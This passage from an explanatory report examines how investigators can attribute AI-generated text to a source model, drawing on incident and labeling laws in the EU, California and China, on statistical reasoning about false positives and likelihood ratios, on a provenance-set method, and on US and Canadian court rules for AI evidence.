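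| California SB 53 | "Critical safety incidents", mostly involving death, injury or catastrophic risk | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Probably, in the description, but there is no required field for it |

Article 73 would have little effect on the hospital case for now. The rules that classify systems as high-risk start applying on December 2, 2027 for uses such as hiring and education, and on August 2, 2028 for regulated products such as medical devices. A general medical chatbot might not be in either group.

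Article 55 is more promising if the original open model has systemic risk, because open-source developers must report incidents too. The 2025 code requires signatories to look for incidents in sources such as police reports and news coverage, and to name the model involved when they report one. But the developer would first need some reason to think the notice came from its model or a derivative. If the investigator can't trace the notice, the developer may not be able to either.

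SB 53 would probably not apply. Its definition of catastrophic risk involves more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The law also covers some smaller incidents, such as unauthorized access to a model's weights that leads to death or injury. That could apply to a stolen private model, but anyone may download weights that the developer has published. People who fine-tune a large open model don't become frontier developers under SB 53 unless they use enough computing power themselves.

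Members of the public can also report incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services, so the hospital could file a report. The hospital would have to describe what happened, but filing wouldn't reveal which model was responsible. California exempts these reports from its public records law, so an outside investigator might never see a developer's report that named a model.

### Provenance rules in California and China

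California's AI Transparency Act comes closer to requiring the model's name, but only for images, video and audio. It applies to generative systems with more than a million monthly users. Their providers must put a hidden disclosure in this content with the company's name, the system's name and version number, the time of creation and a unique identifier, as far as technically feasible and reasonable. They must also offer a free detector that shows this information without revealing personal data.

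If the fake pharmacy photograph came from such a system, the investigator could learn the product and version but might not learn the base model, because a company can sell a customized open model under its own brand. The hospital notice would need no disclosure because it is text.

A 2025 amendment set these duties to begin on August 2, 2026, and added rules for other companies. From January 1, 2027, a site that offers model weights or source code for download may not knowingly provide a generative system that doesn't add the required disclosures. This could affect sites such as Hugging Face, although the law doesn't specify how a site should treat weights that add a disclosure only when run with particular software. From the same date, large social media platforms and search engines must show users any available provenance data and may not knowingly remove it.

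The California law also requires a provider that licenses its system to make licensees keep the disclosure feature. A provider that learns a licensee has removed the feature must revoke the license within 96 hours. With open weights, revoking a license doesn't delete the copies that people already have.

China's labeling rules, which took effect on September 1, 2025, also cover text. Services must add visible labels to many kinds of AI-generated content and put hidden labels in file metadata. The hidden label includes the provider's name or code and a number for the content, but the rules don't require the model's name. An investigator could use that number to request the provider's records.

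Chinese regulators require public generative AI applications to display the name and registration number of the registered model they use. An investigator could use the hidden label to trace a file to a service, then use this notice to trace the service to a named model. If the service customized that model or used several, the name might not identify the exact version.

Under the Chinese rules, a service may also provide content without a visible label if the user asks for this and accepts responsibility for labeling it. The service must then keep a log with information about that user for at least six months. If the forger had obtained the hospital notice this way, the log could identify an account.

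Platforms in China must check uploaded files for hidden labels and tell readers when they find one. If a platform finds no label but detects other signs of AI, it can mark the content as suspected AI output. Users must declare any AI-generated content they post, including content from an open model running on their own laptop, but forgers have a strong incentive not to declare it.

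## How reliable must an attribution be before anyone acts on it?

A match too weak to justify a fine may still be a good reason to ask a company for its logs. The evidence an action requires depends mainly on the harm a mistake would do. The strength of a match depends on the test's error rates and on how many of the models searched did not produce the output.

### Searching two million models

Suppose a hosting site searches 2,000,000 models for unlabeled derivatives of the popular open model in the hospital case, and 200 of them are derivatives. The site's test has a true positive rate of 90%. The table shows the result at two false positive rates.

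| | False positive rate of 0.1% | False positive rate of one in a million |
|---|---|---|
| True derivatives flagged | 180 | 180 |
| Other models flagged | About 2,000 | About 2 |
| Share of matches that are correct | 8% | 99% |

With a 0.1% false positive rate, the search returns about 11 false matches for every real one, because it includes 1,999,800 models that aren't derivatives. The search is still useful, since one in 12 of the matches is a derivative, compared with one in 10,000 of all the models searched. Staff could examine the 2,180 matches more closely, but the site would be wrong to accuse all their makers.

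The second column applies only if the site can lower the false positive rate without missing more derivatives. A stricter threshold usually causes it to miss more.

It is also hard to show that a test's false positive rate is one in a million. If a test produces no false matches in *n* independent trials, its true rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, at 95% confidence. Confirming a rate of one in a million would take about 3 million trials without a false match. The Stemma benchmark had 672 unrelated pairs, so even a perfect score would have shown only that the rate was below about 0.45%. At that rate, the site's search could produce 9,000 false matches. The trials also weren't independent, because Zhang and colleagues drew all their pairs from 56 public models, and one unusual model could cause errors in many pairs.

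Some tests of weights avoid this problem because their p-values come from a mathematical argument instead of a count of past mistakes, but these tests rule out only coincidence.

### Likelihood ratios

A likelihood ratio measures how strongly a piece of evidence supports one explanation over another. It is the probability of the evidence under the first explanation divided by its probability under the second. Forensic scientists often report DNA matches this way. To use the ratio, an investigator multiplies it by the odds before the test:

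odds after the test = odds before the test × likelihood ratio

Suppose 1,000 models could have written the hospital notice and the investigator has no reason to favor any of them. The prior odds that the accused model wrote it are 1 to 999. A style test then gives a result that is 100 times as likely if the accused model wrote the notice as if one of the others did. The odds become 100 to 999, a probability of 100/1,099, or about 9%.

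Suppose the accused model would always produce a given test result, and each of 999 other models would produce it 1% of the time. About ten of the others would then match as well as the accused model does, making it one of about 11 matching models. People often misread such evidence as 99% proof that the accused model produced the output.

Narrowing the list of candidate models through ordinary investigation can help more than a better test. If server records showed that only ten models could have been used, the prior odds for each would be 1 to 9. The same result from the style test would then raise the probability that the attribution is correct to 92%.

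The likelihood ratio also depends on which alternative the investigator considers. In the earlier red-green example, the watermark is strong evidence for the marked family over a human author. But if the "uncensored" version and its compressed copy kept the watermark equally well, the ratio between them would be about 1.

Many attribution tools report similarity scores, which are not likelihood ratios. For example, AttnDiff gave a score of 0.80 to the pair FuseLLM-7B and OpenLLaMA-2-7B, one of the models whose behavior FuseLLM-7B was trained to combine. To interpret that score, an investigator would need to know how often related and unrelated pairs score close to 0.80. If 5% of related pairs and 0.1% of unrelated pairs did, the likelihood ratio would be 50. Zhang and colleagues tested too few unrelated models to estimate a rate as low as 0.1%.

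### When two tests are not independent

The hosting site could run a second test on its 2,180 matches. If that test had a true positive rate of 90% and a false positive rate of 1%, it would keep 162 of the 180 real derivatives and 20 of the 2,000 false matches. About 89% of the remaining matches would be correct.

That calculation assumes that the second test's errors are independent of the first's. They would not be if both tests looked for phrases the open model often uses, and many of the false matches were unrelated models trained on its answers. Those models would tend to pass both tests. If half of the false matches passed the second test, 1,000 would remain alongside the 162 real derivatives, and only 14% of the matches would be correct.

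The correct rule for combining tests A and B is

combined ratio = ratio for A × ratio for B among models that matched on A

The first test's likelihood ratio, its true-match rate divided by its false-match rate, is 0.9/0.001 = 900. If the second test is independent, its ratio is 0.9/0.01 = 90, and the combined ratio is 81,000. If half of the first test's false matches also pass the second test, the second ratio is 0.9/0.5 = 1.8, and the combined ratio is 1,620. Developers can measure the second ratio directly by running the second test on models that the first test wrongly flagged.

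Two tests are more likely to be independent if they examine different things, such as a service's logs and a model's weights, than if both summarize attention weights, as in the Pangu dispute.

### Returning a set of possible sources

A test that returns only one source can be wrong because two candidates fit about equally well. Suppose the probability is 48% for a model's "uncensored" version, 47% for a compressed copy of that version and 5% for everything else. Naming only the most likely model would be right 48% of the time, while naming both would include the right one 95% of the time. A single name is also incomplete for a merged model, which combines the weights of two or more models.

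A longer list is less useful, and a list of every candidate would always be right. Qiu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models*, therefore try to find the shortest list that contains all of a suspect model's sources with a chosen level of confidence. Their method, Model Provenance Sets (MPS), works as follows:

1. Give the suspect and all the candidates the same unfinished sentences. The main experiments used 100,000.
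2. For each sentence, measure the distance between each candidate's reply and the suspect's. The distance is 1 − *s*, where *s* is a similarity score from 0 to 1. One version of MPS compares the next token, and another compares the meaning of the replies.
3. Calculate how far each candidate's average distance is below the average for all candidates, relative to the random variation. Find the candidate that stands out most.
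4. For each sentence, shuffle the distances among the candidates at random, then repeat step 3. After 1,000 rounds of shuffling, the p-value is the share of rounds in which some candidate stood out at least as much as the real one did.
5. If the p-value is no higher than a chosen limit α, usually 5%, move that candidate to the list of possible sources and test the remaining candidates again. Otherwise, stop.

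For example, the chatbot company's model might have an average distance of 0.45 from the popular open model, 0.48 from the "uncensored" version and about 0.67 from each of 48 other candidates. The first round would move the open model to the list, and the second would move the "uncensored" version there. If none of the remaining 48 then stood out, the method would return those two models.

Qiu and colleagues prove that as the number of prompts grows without limit, the probability that the list contains every true source is at least 1 − α. The proof assumes that the prompts are independent samples and that equally distant candidates don't give identical results on every prompt. The guarantee covers only sources among the candidates, so the method can't identify a private model.

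The guarantee limits missed sources but not false ones. A second proof shows that the method finds exactly the right list if every true source is closer to the suspect than every unrelated model by some minimum gap. Halving that gap requires about four times as many prompts, and there may be no gap if an unrelated model learned from the same training data. The stopping rule also treats the remaining candidates as equally distant from the suspect. Unrelated models often aren't, so with enough prompts one of them could end up on the list.

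False inclusions were uncommon in the experiments. Qiu and colleagues collected 455 models from Hugging Face, with 135 million to 3 billion parameters, and tested the method against their documented ancestry. With 50 candidates, two of them true ancestors, the list contained both ancestors 96% of the time and had 2.1 models on average. Even with 100 candidates and α raised to 30%, the average list had fewer than four models. With too few prompts, coverage could fall below the level the method is meant to guarantee, and stable results took between 15,000 and 70,000 prompts. Each prompt is an unfinished sentence, and a commercial chatbot service might well notice or block that many of them.

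The team also compared MPS with methods that test each candidate separately. Separate testing raises the risk of a false match as the number of candidates grows. If each test had a 1% false positive rate and errors were independent, a suspect model unrelated to any of 50 candidates would have about a 39% chance of at least one false match. On an extended version of Nikolić and colleagues' benchmark, MPS was more than 95% accurate, while the other methods became less accurate as lists without a true parent grew longer.

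Qiu and colleagues suggest using the first round's p-value as a "Non-Infringement Score" in ownership disputes. The score averaged above 0.85 for models with no source among the candidates and near zero for derivatives. A high score means that no candidate stood out, which would also happen if the real source was missing from the list, so a score of 0.85 doesn't mean that a model has an 85% chance of being original. A company could get a high score by omitting the model it copied, so the opposing side should have a say in choosing the candidates.

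### What courts ask of expert and machine evidence

Under Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, the side offering an expert witness in a US federal court must show that the testimony will help the judge or jury, is based on enough facts or data, and comes from reliable methods reliably applied. Since 2023 the rule has stated that the judge must find it more likely than not that the testimony meets these requirements. Furman (2026) explains in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* that many courts had been leaving these questions to the jury.

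Rule 702 determines whether a jury may hear the evidence, not whether the evidence proves the case. A well-tested style classifier might satisfy the rule even if its result raises the probability that the suspected model produced the output to only 9%, because the jury can combine that result with server logs and other evidence.

The rule is less clear when no expert testifies. A police officer might paste the hospital notice into an attribution website and tell the court the result without knowing how the website works. The proposed Rule 707 would apply Rule 702's reliability requirements to AI output like this. According to the law firm Proskauer, the committee voted 8–1 in May 2025 to publish the proposal, with the Department of Justice dissenting, and the public could comment until February 16, 2026. Some commenters thought it was too early for a rule. Others, including the American Civil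 Liberties Union, replied that courts were already seeing AI evidence without experts, especially in criminal cases.

On May 7, 2026, the committee decided not to advance the proposal. It revised the text and planned to consult technology experts in the fall. The revised draft covers "artificial intelligence" instead of all "machine-generated" evidence and requires advance notice to the other side. It also ordinarily requires an expert, but in exceptional cases it would let a judge accept other proof, such as convincing validation tests.

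Rule 707 is not in force, and may never be. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated in May that any version was more than three years from taking effect. The committee scheduled a symposium for October to consider whether courts need the rule, according to LCJ's *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee*. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* reports that officials are "inching toward mothballing" the project.

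The law professor Jeffrey Bellin proposes a different solution, which Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (2026) summarizes. Courts generally don't let witnesses repeat what another person told them outside court, because that is hearsay. Bellin would extend the definition of hearsay to AI statements and use the existing exceptions to decide which to admit. The officer then could not simply repeat the website's answer.

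The records that connect a model to a text may also be fake. If the investigator found a saved chat containing the hospital notice, the chat's owner might claim that someone had fabricated it with AI. The committee has a working draft of a rule for such disputes, Rule 901(c), but does not think courts need it yet. Under the draft, the owner would first have to offer enough evidence for a reasonable person to find that the chat was fabricated. The side relying on the chat would then have to show that it was more likely than not authentic.

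Canadian judges have similar, non-binding guidance. *What the Canadian Judicial Council Says About AI and Deepfake Evidence* (Lee, 2026) explains that judges should neither accept a claim of fabrication just because deepfakes exist nor dismiss it without consideration. They should look at the other evidence, including the chain of custody (the record of who held an item and when). For the hospital notice, this would mean saving the original forum page and a hash of its text before anyone runs a test. Ontario is also preparing civil court rules on AI-generated evidence and deepfakes, and *Ontario to formalize civil procedure rules on AI-generated evidence* (Wilbur, 2026) reported that the text was due in November.

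### Matching the evidence to the action

One way to set a threshold is to compare the harm of acting against the wrong model, *C*, with the benefit of acting against the right one, *B*. Acting does more good than harm on average when the probability that the attribution is correct is above

*C* / (*C* + *B*)

If a wrongful removal does 19 times as much harm as a correct removal does good, the attribution must have a 19/20, or 95%, chance of being right to justify removal. The threshold for an inquiry is only 5% if an unnecessary inquiry does a nineteenth as much harm as a successful one does good.

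The probabilities in the next table are proposals based on this reasoning, not on a law, a court ruling or a forensic standard. Someone who weighed the harms differently would choose other numbers. The last column shows how strong the evidence would have to be if the prior odds were 1 to 999.

| Action | What the evidence should establish | Proposed minimum probability | Likelihood ratio needed |
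|---|---|---|---|
| Open an inquiry | A possible link to a model or service | 5% | About 53 |
| Warn a model's users | That the model or its family was probably involved | 50% | About 1,000 |
| Remove a model from a host | The exact derivative | 95% | About 19,000 |
| Impose a penalty | The exact model or service and the person or company responsible | 99%, with support from a record or an independent test | About 99,000 |

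The 9% result from the style test would justify an inquiry. The investigator could ask the chatbot company to preserve its logs, and should ask early because the company may soon delete them. An inquiry can still be a burden, so a site with 2,180 weak matches might start with checks that don't involve the models' makers.

Patients need a warning about the hospital notice at once, and the hospital can warn them without knowing which model wrote it. But a warning to a model's users could damage the developer's reputation if the attribution is wrong. At 50% confidence in the attribution, the warning should describe the link as unconfirmed, and whoever issues it should correct it if later evidence points to a different source.

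A host may be able to remove a model without attributing the notice to it. If the "uncensored" version readily writes fake medical notices and the host's rules prohibit such models, a direct test of the model is enough. The 95% threshold applies when a host removes a model because it concludes that the model wrote the notice. If a host removed 1,000 models at exactly that threshold, about 50 removals would be mistakes. With weaker evidence, a host could briefly suspend downloads while it investigates. Removal does less good once many people have copies.

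The law sets the minimum standard of proof for a penalty. US civil cases usually require proof that a claim is more likely than not true, and criminal cases require proof beyond a reasonable doubt. The proposed 99% threshold is stricter than the civil standard because the probability is itself uncertain. If the investigator overestimated the prior odds by a factor of ten, a calculated 99% should have been 91%.

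Current benchmarks cannot show that a test meets these thresholds. A test with a true positive rate of 90% needs a false positive rate of about 9 in a million to reach a likelihood ratio of 99,000. Confirming that rate would take about 330,000 independent trials with no false match. For now, the evidence for a penalty would normally have to include records.

### What a validation study needs

Furman's report includes a draft note on how judges might apply Rule 707. It asks whether developers have validated a system in circumstances "sufficiently similar to the case at hand". For model attribution, a study would need at least the following:

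- **Unseen derivatives.** The study should use fine-tunes, merges and compressed copies that the developers didn't use to design the test or choose its threshold. It should also vary the settings and count failed replies. In the DistDNA experiments, Hu and colleagues fixed their reference data and classifiers before testing 36 combinations of settings, and kept 682 empty replies in the results.
- **Sibling models.** Unrelated models are easy to tell apart, so a study that includes only those will make a test look better than it is. In the hospital case, the study would need several derivatives of the same open model, some of them fine-tuned on medical text. It should report errors in identifying the family and the exact version separately.
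- **Missing sources.** The study should repeat its tests with the true source removed from the list of candidates and report how often the method names a wrong model instead of giving no answer.
- **Adversaries.** Stemma's results assume that a model's provider doesn't try to detect its questions or change the answers. The AttnDiff study includes an attacker who knows the method, obtains some of the test prompts and trains the model to hide the signal. The researchers then check whether this also works on prompts the attacker has never seen. A study should do the same for forgery, by having someone try to make an innocent model match.
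- **Blind testing.** Someone other than the analyst should prepare the samples and keep the answers until the analyst has submitted a result. The analyst shouldn't know which model investigators suspect or how many samples have a match. Some cases should have no correct candidate, so that an analyst who always names a model will make mistakes.
- **A route to contest the result.** The accused party should receive the tested text, the list of candidates, the software version and the raw scores, and have a chance to repeat the test. The draft note also asks whether independent evaluators can get access to the system.

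The accused can't check an attribution without access to the method behind it, but that access is hard to give when the method depends on a watermark key or planted prompt that must stay secret. A court could let an independent expert test the method under a confidentiality order, using texts that both sides supply. The expert could then report the error rates without revealing the key or prompt.
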